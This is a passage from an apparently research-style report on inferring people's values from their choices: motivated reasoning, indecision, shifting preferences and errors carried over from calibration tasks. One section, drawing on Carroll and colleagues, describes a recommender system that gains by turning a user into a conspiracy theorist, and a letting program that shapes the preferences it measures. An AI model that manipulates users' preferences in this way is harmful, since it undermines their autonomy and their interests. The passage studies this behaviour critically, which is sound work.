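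Even a clear asymmetry would not prove that someone was reasoning badly. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, summarise an argument by Melnikoff and Strohminger that people treat the gap between how they expected to feel and how they do feel as evidence. Once a model includes that hidden evidence, wishful updating can be consistent with Bayes' theorem. A bias parameter fitted without it would then reflect the missing evidence rather than bad reasoning.

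### Stakes that someone else assigns

Motivated reasoning can occur when a reward is assigned, as well as when people's own values are at stake. Debating competitions are an example. Organisers assign each team a side at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions. The debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their assigned side and became more confident in their position. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed the effect. In an earlier working paper, Schwardmann and colleagues also reported shifts in attitudes, even though the debaters learned their side only shortly before the debate.

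The debaters' goal was as artificial as earning points on a grid, but believing what they said could help them achieve it. Participants steering a marker have no such reason to hold a convenient belief. The important feature of a calibration task is therefore whether it makes a particular belief useful to the participant, which an experimenter can arrange.

In a representative survey, Stötzer and Zimmermann (2022), *A Note on Motivated Cognition and Discriminatory Beliefs*, varied whether participants needed to justify taking money from an out-group. Participants who needed a justification thought less of the group's members. An observer who saw only the low opinion and the decision to take money would probably conclude that the opinion caused the decision, even though the opinion came at least partly from the need to justify the decision.

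These studies suggest that an investigator could estimate k better by assigning people a side and measuring how far their beliefs move. Applying that estimate to someone's own life would also require m, how much that person wants to reach a given conclusion, which nobody assigns. The effect on the debaters was also smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, so k may depend on the setting. Still, an estimate from debaters would be a better starting point than the estimate of zero from a grid game.

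### When a model misreads an excuse

Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between $2 for a charity and $1 for herself. A dollar for the charity is worth 80 cents to her, so she values the donation at $1.60, which is $0.60 more than the dollar for herself. In calibration on choices between larger and smaller payments, β was 3 and confusing wording had no effect. The Boltzmann rule then predicts that she will donate 86% of the time.

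Now suppose the appeal is worded in a slightly confusing way, which gives her an excuse to keep the money. The excuse offsets 0.50 of the donation's advantage, so she acts as if donating were better by only 0.10 and donates 57% of the time. An investigator who trusts the calibration infers a difference of 0.10 from the 57%, and concludes that she values a dollar for the charity at 55 cents.

The mistake can leave her worse off if a program manages her money and has to choose between sending $10 to the charity and keeping $7 for her. If the program estimates that she values each dollar to the charity at 55 cents, it calculates that the donation is worth $5.50 to her and keeps the $7. If she actually values each dollar at 80 cents, the donation is worth $8 to her, and she would have preferred to give.

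The estimate also depends on how often she happens to have an excuse. If half of the appeals are confusing, she donates about 72% of the time overall, and the investigator puts the value of a charity dollar at 65 cents. A second investigator who saw her on a street with more confusing appeals would get a lower figure for the same woman. (Being torn between giving and keeping may make her choices more random as well, which would be a separate problem.)

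### A mistake or a wish to keep the money

The example assumed that 80 cents was the true value and that the excuse distorted her choices. Suppose instead that a dollar for the charity is worth 55 cents to her, and that refusing a clear appeal makes her feel guilty, which is as bad for her as losing 50 cents. The donation itself is better by 0.10, and avoiding the guilt adds 0.50, so she donates 86% of the time when she has no excuse. A confusing appeal removes the guilt, and she donates 57% of the time. Her choices are the same as before, but now 55 cents is the true value, and her choices after clear appeals overstate it.

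More choices of this kind cannot settle which account is correct, but some of Exley and Kessler's results favour the second. People who uncovered every amount still reacted to the zero, practice did not stop them from doing so, and the effect faded when participants could no longer appear confused. Exley and Kessler suggest that participants may have known what they were doing, and speculate that people may want to make these errors. If so, they note, it is an open question whether correcting the errors would make people worse off.

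The participants were free to take the money, however. Someone who cared only about keeping it could have taken it every time, with or without a zero, and earned more. The participants took it more often when they had an excuse, which suggests that they also cared about being generous, or at least about seeming generous to themselves or the experimenter. An investigator could add that concern to the reward function. The woman would then want to keep some of the money and also think well of herself, and a confusing appeal would let her do both. Her choice would not be a mistake on this account, although many people would hesitate to say that a program serving her should supply her with excuses.

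People's advance choices can help show whether an excuse for not giving is a mistake or a preference. A woman who sets up a standing donation so that she cannot talk herself out of giving is treating her later excuses as mistakes, whereas if she crosses the road to avoid the collector, she is treating the guilt as something to escape. Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Giving as a self-control problem*, estimated a model in which people's concern for others changes with their state, and found evidence that some people knowingly commit themselves to altruism and others to selfishness. The same excuse may therefore be an error for one person and a preference for another, so a single bias parameter for the whole population would misdescribe many people. Advance choices are an imperfect guide, because someone who sets up a standing donation may also be protecting her self-image.

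## When goals conflict or preferences shift

The woman who gives after a clear appeal and keeps the money after a confusing one may be making excuses. She may also want both to give and to keep the money, and have no settled view of how to weigh the two. Reward inference has difficulty with people like her even when they are honest with themselves, because it looks for one fixed reward function. An assigned reward is a fixed function, so players in the delivery game could use arithmetic to decide whether to cross some brick to reach a coin. The woman choosing a flat hasn't been given an exchange rate between gardens and commuting time, and if she settles on one herself, it may not last.

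### Options that a person cannot rank

Suppose flat A scores 3 for its garden and 1 for its commute, while flat B scores 1 and 4. If the garden carries 70% of the weight, A scores higher overall, 2.4 to 1.9. If it carries 50%, B scores higher, 2.5 to 2. Someone who finds every weight from 50% to 70% reasonable cannot say which flat is better, and economists call such preferences incomplete. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes a model that Robert Aumann proposed in 1962, in which a person has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value.

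Her indecision is different from indifference. If the landlord of flat A lowers the rent slightly, a change worth 0.1 to the tenant, an indifferent tenant will now take A, but the undecided woman still can't choose, because B remains ahead by 0.4 when the garden carries half the weight.

She has to live somewhere, so she will choose anyway. She might go with a passing mood, or she might choose to let chance decide, which economists call deliberate randomisation. Randomising can make sense for someone cautious who judges each option by whichever of her utility functions is least favourable to it. If flat A is worth 1 by one function and 0 by another, and flat B is the reverse, the lowest value of each is 0. A coin toss between them has an expected value of 0.5 by both functions.

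### Different answers to the same question

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) tested whether 80 students in Los Angeles would deliberately randomise their choices. Each question offered two lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. Some questions were easy, such as a choice between 85 tokens for certain and a lottery that paid 96 on one face and no more than 16 on the others. Others were hard, such as a choice between prizes of 13, 30, 51 and 81 tokens and prizes of 19, 32, 38 and 86, which have the same average.

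In one part of the experiment, the students answered each question three times, with other questions in between. Each question also came up a fourth time with the extra option of paying one token to let a simulated coin decide. In a later part, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that the questions would repeat.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% still did. Between a third and a half of the students changed their answer on any given hard question, but never more than 6% did on a question with a clearly better option. Paying for the coin toss appealed to 29% of students at least once. Asked afterwards why they had given different answers in a row, 79% said they had done it deliberately, and they typically talked about hedging. (Only one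 randomly chosen round counted towards these payments, so answering both ways could not secure a share of each lottery. It amounted to tossing a coin between them.)

Mood or forgetfulness cannot easily explain why someone answers the same question differently when it is asked twice in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person's utility function stays the same while a question is being repeated, and that people gather no new information. On those assumptions, only deliberate randomisation explains why 61% of students changed their answers in both parts of the study. They concede that their data do not rule out preferences that shift at every question.

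The behaviour also appeared with larger stakes and in choices other than lotteries. In short follow-up experiments that asked one question three times in a row, half the participants changed their answer when the stakes were ten times higher. So did 34% of those choosing between amounts of money at different dates, and 42% of those dividing money among other participants. The last two results are more relevant to people's own values, since no experimenter had told these participants how patient or fair to be.

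Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that, after accounting for question difficulty, differences in expected utility explained little about who changed their answers. But their hard questions all had very small utility differences and their easy ones all had large differences, so difficulty and utility difference were almost the same variable. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the answers to repeated questions spaced far apart, they found that people were more inconsistent the closer they were to indifference. They found the same in a new experiment that included 30 pairs of intermediate difficulty. Participants in that experiment could also choose a probability of getting each lottery, and those probabilities did not match how often they picked each lottery when the question was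 repeated.

This would be good news for calibration, because the Boltzmann rule predicts the same pattern. However, the reanalysis covers the repetitions that were far apart, and it is harder to explain the 71% who changed their answers when questions were repeated in a row as noise. The two teams drew different conclusions about paying to randomise, but their results were similar. In another experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, people chose a coin toss that cost money only 4.5% of the time, and 25% of the 221 participants did so at least once, compared with 29% in the original study. A substantial minority will pay to have the decision made for them, but only rarely.

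A question may also be hard for reasons other than how close the options are in value. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the original design and again found persistent inconsistency. It was related to conflicts between noticeable features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, and neither task difficulty nor mental load explained it. This looks more like the conflict of the woman torn between a garden and a short commute than like misreading a number.

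### Letting people decline to choose

Most experiments make participants choose an option, so a person who cannot rank two options looks much like one who made a mistake. Nielsen and Rigotti let people skip comparisons between lotteries. They used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid that person according to what the estimates predicted for a question the person never saw. Skipping a comparison only kept it out of the estimate.

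In the main sample, 39% of people skipped at least one comparison because they did not know which lottery they preferred, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mainly unsure of their own taste for risk. People could also have been unsure of the odds, since the lotteries depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. But 36% of those who felt certain about the odds still skipped at least one comparison, and giving everyone the exact odds made almost no difference. When the lotteries were more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people skipped at least one comparison.

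The same people also answered the comparisons without being allowed to skip. Their choices then broke transitivity far more often, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the comparisons that people had skipped or marked as ties explained about a third of these violations. In addition, 95% of people contradicted at least one firm preference that they had stated when they were free to skip. These contradictions clustered on the questions that other people skipped, which suggests that many of them come from real indecision. Nielsen and Rigotti still think that in tasks this simple, making people choose gives a fairly good picture of their tastes. (Their payment scheme has its critics, since it did not strictly reward people for being truthful about when they were undecided.)

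In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered students up to five headsets at a time, and a quarter of the students would win a headset they had picked. One group had to choose every time, while the other could put off a choice for a fee of £1 or 50p. The group that could wait generally chose more consistently. Among those who had to choose, students who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness were more likely to contradict themselves. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which people could select several options at once. Models of stable preferences that allowed for ties and for options people could not rank fit nearly 60% of participants well.

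The danger for reward inference lies in choices that people could not refuse. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare will look less than fully rational to a system learning from her, because she may choose differently when offered the same pair again. In this report's terms, the system would lower β.

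### One noisy reward or two precise ones

Suppose a letting program shows a woman pairs of flats, one with a garden and the other with a short commute. She picks the garden in 70% of the pairs. In calibration, her β was 3, which means she chose the option with the higher assigned reward 95% of the time when the rewards differed by 1.

An investigator using a single reward function can explain the 70% either by keeping the garden flat's advantage at 1 and lowering β to 0.85, or by keeping β at 3 and reducing the advantage to 0.28.

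Now suppose she has two goals. When she is thinking about her weekends, the garden flat is better by 1, and when she is thinking about her mornings, the short commute is better by 1. In both frames of mind she chooses with a β of 3. If weekends are on her mind for 72% of the pairs, she picks the garden 70% of the time:

0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 ≈ 0.70

This is a mixture of two rewards, a kind of preference noise in which her values jump between two points instead of scattering around one. More pairs of the same type would never show which account is right, but the table shows that other pairs would, if she still thinks about weekends for the same share of the time.

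| What the program offers | One reward, β = 0.85 | Two rewards, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Garden against short commute: picks the garden | 70% | 70% |
| Both advantages twice as large: picks the garden | 84% | 72% |
| A flat against one that is worse by 2 on either goal: picks the better flat | 84% | 99.8% |

The last row is the most useful because a careless person sometimes takes a flat that is worse in every way, whereas a torn person almost never does. The students in Los Angeles mostly behaved like the torn person, since their answers varied a lot on hard questions and hardly at all when one option was clearly better. A single reward that differs very little between the options on hard questions would also produce that pattern, so the investigator needs to vary the size of the advantages too.

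The mixture fits better but uses extra parameters, and it does not determine which flat the program should choose. The 72% measures how often weekends are on her mind while she looks at flats. If she searches on sunny Saturdays, it is a poor guide to how she will feel on the train every weekday for the next three years. The program could therefore choose badly if it weighted each goal by how often she acts on it, which would put the garden ahead by 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44.

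### Values made on the spot

People with conflicting goals have those goals before anyone asks about them. But when a choice is unfamiliar, people often form a preference while they answer, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* from a review of decision research. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information.

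Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec made the best-known case for arbitrary values in 2003. They asked people whether they would buy various products at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits named higher prices. But people still priced the products sensibly relative to one another, such as offering more for the better of two wines. Attempts to repeat the finding have produced effects of very different sizes, some of them small, so the evidence doesn't show that a random number can set any price.

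When the effect occurs, a model with a fixed reward and a fixed β would give overconfident estimates. Suppose an irrelevant number leads a woman to value a garden at $140 a month, and all her later answers stay within $5 of that figure. The investigator concludes from this consistency that she knows exactly what a garden is worth to her. With a different number at the start, she might have been equally consistent around $60. If her neighbour happened to start at $60, the investigator would report a difference in taste between the two women. This problem doesn't arise with assigned rewards, because an irrelevant number can't change a value printed on a card.

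### Values changed by choosing

In a free-choice experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists long explained this change as people justifying their choice to themselves.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man rates two posters 6 out of 10 each, but his ratings are imprecise and he actually likes one at 7 and the other at 5. He chooses the one he likes more 90% of the time. If his second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen poster will lead by an average of 1.6 points (2 points in nine cases out of ten, and −2 in the tenth). The gap appears because his choice reflects a preference he already had but his first ratings didn't capture.

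One solution is to add a control group who give both sets of ratings before they choose. Choosing cannot have influenced those ratings, so any gap between the posters comes from the statistical effect alone. If the gap is 1.6 points in the control group and 2.1 in the usual order, choosing accounts for 0.5. Another solution is to have people choose without seeing the options, so that the choice cannot reveal anything about their tastes. According to Kanwal and Tran, choices do change preferences, mostly when the preferences were already weak or uncertain. Preferences based on a person's own values are more likely to be weak or uncertain than preferences set by a number on a card.

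Suppose a woman starts out indifferent between two neighbourhoods, and each time she picks one, its value to her rises by 0.5. With a β of 3, there is a 77% chance that she picks the same neighbourhood four times in a row. If choosing had no effect on her preferences, the chance would be 12.5%. An investigator who assumed a fixed reward function would take four identical choices as strong evidence that she had preferred that neighbourhood all along, even though a different first choice could just as easily have led her to prefer the other.

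Growing consistency can have a more innocent cause. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that students who had to choose a headset every time became more consistent as the experiment went on, probably because they were working out what they liked. In that case, the later choices are a better guide to their preferences, and an investigator who weighted all the choices equally would underestimate β.

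### Plans that people abandon

The short-sighted man at the lift counts later benefits at 0.4 of their worth. On Sunday evening, the effort of Monday's climb and the health it brings are both in the future, so he discounts them equally. The stairs look better by 0.4, and he plans to take them. On Monday the effort is immediate and only the health benefit is discounted, so the lift looks better by 0.8. With a β of 3, he would plan on the stairs 77% of the time on Sunday and take the lift 92% of the time on Monday.

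An investigator who assumes the man has one reward function, and gives his plans and actions equal weight, would conclude that the lift is better for him by 0.1 and that he hardly cares which he takes. An investigator who looks only at his choices in the mornings would conclude that the lift is better by 0.8. If the man's long-term view is correct, the stairs are better by 1.

A bias parameter for short-sightedness can account for reversals like this if the calibration task produces them. Collecting points on a grid probably won't, because the points all turn into money at the end of the session and offer no immediate relief or pleasure. The studies that Kanwal and Tran review find short-sightedness in decisions about unpleasant tasks, personal finances and medical treatment. They also report that hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risk, so a parameter fitted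 to participants who are well fed and calm may not hold for the same people at other times.

But people can abandon a plan without being short-sighted. The man's knee may hurt on Monday, for example. Bhatia and Loomes's simulations showed that noise can also look like a reversal, and a third of the people in Agranov and Ortoleva's follow-up changed their minds about money at different dates within three consecutive questions. An investigator needs to compare several of the same person's plans with what they do on several mornings before drawing strong conclusions from the difference.

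### Change over years

Some changes in what people value happen too slowly to observe in an experiment lasting an hour or two. Kanwal and Tran describe adolescents as especially sensitive to novelty and to the approval of their peers, while older adults give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability. Surveys also show lasting differences in values between generations.

Suppose a woman of 25 prefers living in the city centre to living in a suburb by 1 unit of reward, and this difference falls steadily until, at 35, she prefers the suburb by 1. With a β of 3, she would choose the centre 95% of the time at 25 and 5% of the time at 35. Over the decade she would choose each about half the time, so an investigator who assumed a fixed reward would conclude that she chooses at random or doesn't care, even though she cares a good deal in most years.

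The order of her choices gives the change away, because random choices would be scattered and hers come in two blocks. Political scientists use models that let a person's position drift over time, and an investigator could do the same with a reward function. A simpler method is to discard old choices. Both work best when there is plenty of recent behaviour, as there is for groceries. Most people choose where to live only a few times, so by the time an investigator had enough choices to estimate what the woman wants, she might want something else. (Changing behaviour is not proof of changing values either, since someone new to a city may choose differently as she gets to know it.)

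### Which version of the person to serve

Even a perfect record of how someone's preferences changed would leave open which of them a machine should act on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this out formally. In their model, the person has a cognitive state θ at each step, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines which reward function the person uses. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The value of a course of action over H steps is then

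U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the state of the world, a is the machine's action, and the sum runs over the steps from t = 0 to H − 1. The formula is incomplete until somebody decides which θ to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each step | The machine gains by making people easier to please |
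| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it succeeds |
| The person at the start | Old preferences get locked in, even if the later person is miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine cannot help anyone to develop further |
| The person at each step, provided that the machine leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
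| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay off |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the machine did nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

In one example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this at first and rate it at −100, but once converted he would rate each further exposure to conspiracy content at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that maximizes his initial reward function would leave him alone, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when it started, it would keep him one.

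Carroll and colleagues treat correcting for a person's cognitive biases as choosing one version of that person as the correct one. An investigator who uses a calibrated short-sightedness parameter to conclude that the stairs are better for the man has sided with the plan he made on Sunday. That may well be right, but the calibration did not establish it. The experimenter decides what counts as a mistake in an assigned task, but treating Monday's choice as a mistake in the man's own life is a judgement about which of his preferences should count.

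The letting program may also influence the preferences it estimates. If it mostly shows the woman flats in the centre, she may come to prefer the centre, and her choices will then seem to confirm the program's estimate.

Later papers address the problem but still depend on such a judgement. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers aim to regulate how a system influences people's preferences over time, so that the changes are ones people would endorse on reflection and do not result from manipulation, but someone still has to decide which changes those are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that designing a personalised assistant around a user's currently inferred preferences assumes that the user's values are fixed. It extends the question to a population whose norms are changing. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer to what is best for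 a person whose preferences change, but they take some comfort in people managing to help one another acceptably without one.

### Building conflict and change into an assigned task

An assigned task can be hard enough to leave people undecided even when they all want the same thing. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had people bet on which of two shapes was larger. All of them presumably wanted to win, but many could not tell which bet was better. When asked what chance of winning would be as good as the bet, some gave a range. These people also chose to mix the two bets in a way that even very flexible models of complete preferences cannot explain. A calibration could include questions like these to measure how people behave when they cannot decide.

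Those people were unsure about the facts. It is harder for an experimenter to assign people a conflict between values. Suppose an experimenter awards garden points and commute points, then converts both into money at the end. If participants know the exchange rate, they can calculate which choice earns the most. If the rate is secret, they are again unsure about a fact, like the students in Tennessee whose cards showed a range. The experimenter could instead pay in two things people already care about, such as money for themselves and money for a charity. The conflict would then be real, but the right trade-off would depend on the participants' own values, so the experimenter would no longer know the right answer.

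This last design could still measure some errors. Choosing an option that gives less to both the participant and the charity is a mistake for anyone who values both, however they weigh them, so such questions could help separate response noise from conflict. But some people mix their answers for other reasons. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people 20 simultaneous repetitions of the same choice, and a sizeable fraction varied their answers in every kind of task, even when one option was plainly better.

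An experimenter can also change the value of red tiles halfway through a game and measure how long people keep following the old rule. (In Eckstein and colleagues' box task, only the coin's location changed, not its value.) The experimenter could imitate an acquired taste by making a tile worth more each time someone steps on it. A participant who knows that rule can work out in advance which taste would earn the most and start acquiring it. The man at the lift has no such rule to work from, and he may not believe that he could ever enjoy the stairs.

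A participant also has no loyalty to the old value of a red tile. Once the experimenter changes it, anyone who still acts on the old value is making a mistake. By contrast, a man who has given up on getting fit may think that he has come to his senses or that he has let himself down, and an investigator has no score sheet for deciding which is true.

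## Which errors carry over from assigned to own values

Some mistakes don't depend on what a person wants. Someone who sometimes presses the wrong button in a lift would probably do so just as often in an experiment that paid him to reach a particular floor. If most errors are like this, an investigator can measure them under an assigned reward and allow for them when people pursue their own values.

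*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) divides a decision into two parts. Characterisation means working out what the options are and what each would lead to. Selection means judging those consequences and picking the best. An experimenter who assigns a reward judges the consequences for participants, but participants still have to understand their options, so a calibration can measure how often they misunderstand them.

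Suppose one flat costs $350 a week and an otherwise identical one costs $1,450 a month. The first costs more, at about $1,517 a month, but anyone who multiplies the weekly rent by four will get $1,400 and choose it. A researcher who overlooked this mistake would conclude that something about the first flat was worth at least $67 a month to the tenant. An experimenter could measure how many people make the mistake when they rent imaginary flats for points. Fewer might make it when the lease is real and they check their sums, but the error rate has no obvious connection with what they value in a flat.

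### Lotteries without the risk

Attitudes to risk are a good test of this argument because economists have long disagreed about whether they reflect tastes or mistakes. People usually prefer a small chance of a prize to receiving the lottery's average winnings for certain, but they prefer the certain amount when the chance is large. These preferences reverse for losses, which people also weigh more heavily than gains. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes these patterns.

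Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the same patterns appear without risk. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the "deterministic mirror" version, they would receive the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. A mirror works like an assigned reward because its value is fixed by arithmetic and, unlike a lottery's, doesn't depend on how the participant feels about risk.

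In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Their tendency to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones was 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and their tendency to give losses extra weight was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors of this type with mirrors also gave lotteries values further from the lotteries' average winnings (a correlation of 0.62).

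Oprea suspects that the distortions arise because people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough impression. In line with this, the distortions were larger among people who answered quickly or who gave different answers when a task was repeated. Difficult sums do not seem to be the cause, since describing a 75% chance as 3 boxes out of 4, instead of 75 out of 100, made little difference.

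If Oprea is right, investigators could use mirrors to correct for errors in people's own valuations. Suppose a woman values a 10% chance of $25 at $6, and also values its mirror at $6, although the mirror is worth $2.50. If the same shortcut produced both answers, the investigator can subtract the $3.50 error from her price for the lottery and conclude that she is neutral towards risk. But if she thought the mirror was a lottery, the $3.50 measures how much she likes long shots, and subtracting it removes the preference the investigator was trying to find.

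### Did people mistake the mirrors for lotteries?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and concluded that a confusing design had produced the result. Three-quarters of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

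Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also explained how careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose four-fifths of people correctly value a mirror at $2.50 and the rest pick a random number between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, raising the overall average to $4.50. For a mirror worth $22.50, the same carelessness lowers the average to $20.50. The group seems to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although nobody in it has that tendency.

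In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) pointed out that his critics had switched from averages to medians. A median can be exactly right even when a large minority err in the same direction. Among people with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of every mirror he checked was still off in the direction prospect theory predicts (p < 0.001 for each). The correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong in this group as in the others.

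Oprea also disputed that the comprehension questions measured confusion. He had designed them to teach people the rules, with unlimited attempts and no reward for answering correctly the first time. Errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half during training, and only 10% of participants treated the mirror as a lottery on all three questions that could reveal this mistake. People who made more errors in training also departed further from average winnings in the lotteries, where there was no mirror to misunderstand. He thinks the errors mostly reflect low effort.

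The averages among careful participants are better evidence for Oprea's account than the direction of their errors. When the right answer is $2.50 on a scale that runs to $25, nine out of ten random answers will be too high, so we would expect most errors to agree with prospect theory whatever caused them. The correlation between mirror and lottery errors could also reflect inattention, because someone who pays little attention to mirrors probably pays little attention to lotteries as well. Investigators could still use mirrors to identify careless participants, but people who get bored with imaginary boxes may pay close attention when they sign a lease.

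In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but thinks Oprea drew the wrong conclusion from them. Kahneman and Tversky had based prospect theory on general principles of perception, such as sensitivity to changes, and regarded the resulting choices as irrational. On this view, the patterns unsurprisingly also appear without risk, and they still describe how people respond to risk. Wakker mentions earlier work that used prospect theory to remove such distortions from people's stated preferences and get closer to what they really want. An investigator would use a calibrated bias parameter in the same way.

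### The dispute in 2026

Bernheim and colleagues have since run the largest test, with more than 4,000 people across several experiments. Their riskless tasks resembled lotteries, but participants chose between options instead of stating prices. In a risky task, a participant might choose between $16 for certain and a bag in which half the tickets paid $30 and half paid nothing. In the matching riskless task, every ticket in the bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.5 × $30.

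The experiments tested for two patterns. One was a general preference for the safe option even when little money was at stake. In the risky tasks, people chose the safe option 74% of the time, whereas someone who cared only about average winnings would have chosen it half the time. The other was the common ratio effect, in which people become more willing to gamble when the chances of winning both prizes shrink by the same factor, for example to a 20% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $30. Shrinking the chances reduced safe choices by 15 percentage points.

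Both patterns also appeared in the riskless tasks when participants chose without help. To reduce confusion, Bernheim and colleagues had some participants write down the chance of drawing each ticket and what it paid before they chose. In another experiment, a red box reminded participants that the task involved no risk. With these aids, the patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. They were also weak among people who had filled in the details of the riskless tasks correctly.

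The researchers conclude that people had mostly mistaken the riskless tasks for risky ones. They found more limited support for two other explanations. Some people may have treated a sure amount as a lottery to avoid the arithmetic, and others may have disliked options when they were unsure they had calculated the value correctly. None of these explanations implies that people's choices under risk are mistakes.

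This is strong evidence against inferring a shared error from matching patterns alone. It does not refute Oprea on every point, because his main patterns were different and came from prices. Writing down the details may also have made people think harder, which would reduce their use of shortcuts as well as their confusion. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack an agreed test of whether a riskless task is a fair match for a risky one. If the riskless task is too easy, it removes the errors it should reproduce, and if it looks too much like a lottery, people will mistake it for one.

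Even if the mirrors misled people, complexity can still distort how they price real lotteries. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, had 252 people value pairs of gambles with equal average winnings, such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. When participants named a prize that, with a 20% chance of winning it, would be as good as each gamble, most named a larger prize for the 2% chance of $30. When they named a probability of winning $30 that would be as good as each gamble, most named a higher probability for the 20% chance of $3. Across all the pairs, four ways of asking produced four different patterns of preference.

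Random errors that cancel out on average cannot easily explain this. Shubatt and Yang suggest that people's answers drift towards the prices they find hardest to compare with the gamble. In their model, the level of a valuation is unreliable, but the difference between two valuations can still be informative if both were equally hard to make. An investigator could therefore learn more by comparing answers to two questions of matched format and difficulty than by carrying over a fixed correction from assigned values.

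### A card worth two dollars

Mistakes about how an experiment works may also carry over. Cason and Plott tested for them in 2014 by giving people a card worth $2 and asking for the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then drew a price at random. If it was higher than the seller's price, the seller received the drawn price. Otherwise, the seller kept the card and exchanged it for $2. The best answer was $2. For example, someone who asked for $3 would keep the card if the drawn price was $2.50, and so receive 50 cents less than by selling it.

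Many people gave other answers, and Cason and Plott attributed these errors to misunderstanding the procedure. A seller who believes she will receive whatever price she names has good reason to ask for more than the card is worth. If she makes the same mistake when selling her own mug, a researcher may conclude that owning the mug has made her value it more. Cason and Plott argued that some apparent oddities in people's preferences could be such errors.

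Their argument is plausible, but Bernheim and colleagues list it among the studies that rely on matching patterns, so the same caution applies. The mug's owner might both misunderstand the procedure and be attached to the mug, so finding an error in the card's price does not show how much of the mug's price that error explains.

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated the task and two related ones with over 3,800 people. Participants priced the card more accurately when it was worth more, and less accurately when the random price could come from a wider range. Paying for every decision, for one chosen at random or for none made no difference to the errors. When a second-price auction replaced the random draw, people made fewer errors but the results were otherwise similar. The researchers doubt that misunderstanding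 explains the errors, because they took strict measures to ensure that people understood the task and paid attention.

The effect of the price range matters for calibration, whatever its cause, because the same tendency can carry over between two tasks and produce a different error in dollars. Suppose a man's answer always moves a fifth of the way from the true value towards the middle of the range. He will price a $2 card correctly when prices run from $0 to $4, but will ask for $2.60 when they run from $0 to $10. An investigator who calibrated with that card on the narrow range would find no error, and would then take the extra 60 cents on the wider range as a sign of what the man valued.

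People also make mistakes when they only have to pick an option. In a choice experiment, participants choose between products or policies that differ in several features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much participants value each feature. Luchini and Watson (2014), in *Are choice experiments reliable?*, assigned the values in advance and found that the method failed to get people to choose the options with the highest payoffs. Making the choices more salient or paying participants for them did little to help. Caputo and colleagues had better results with tokens, so how much people err probably depends on the design.

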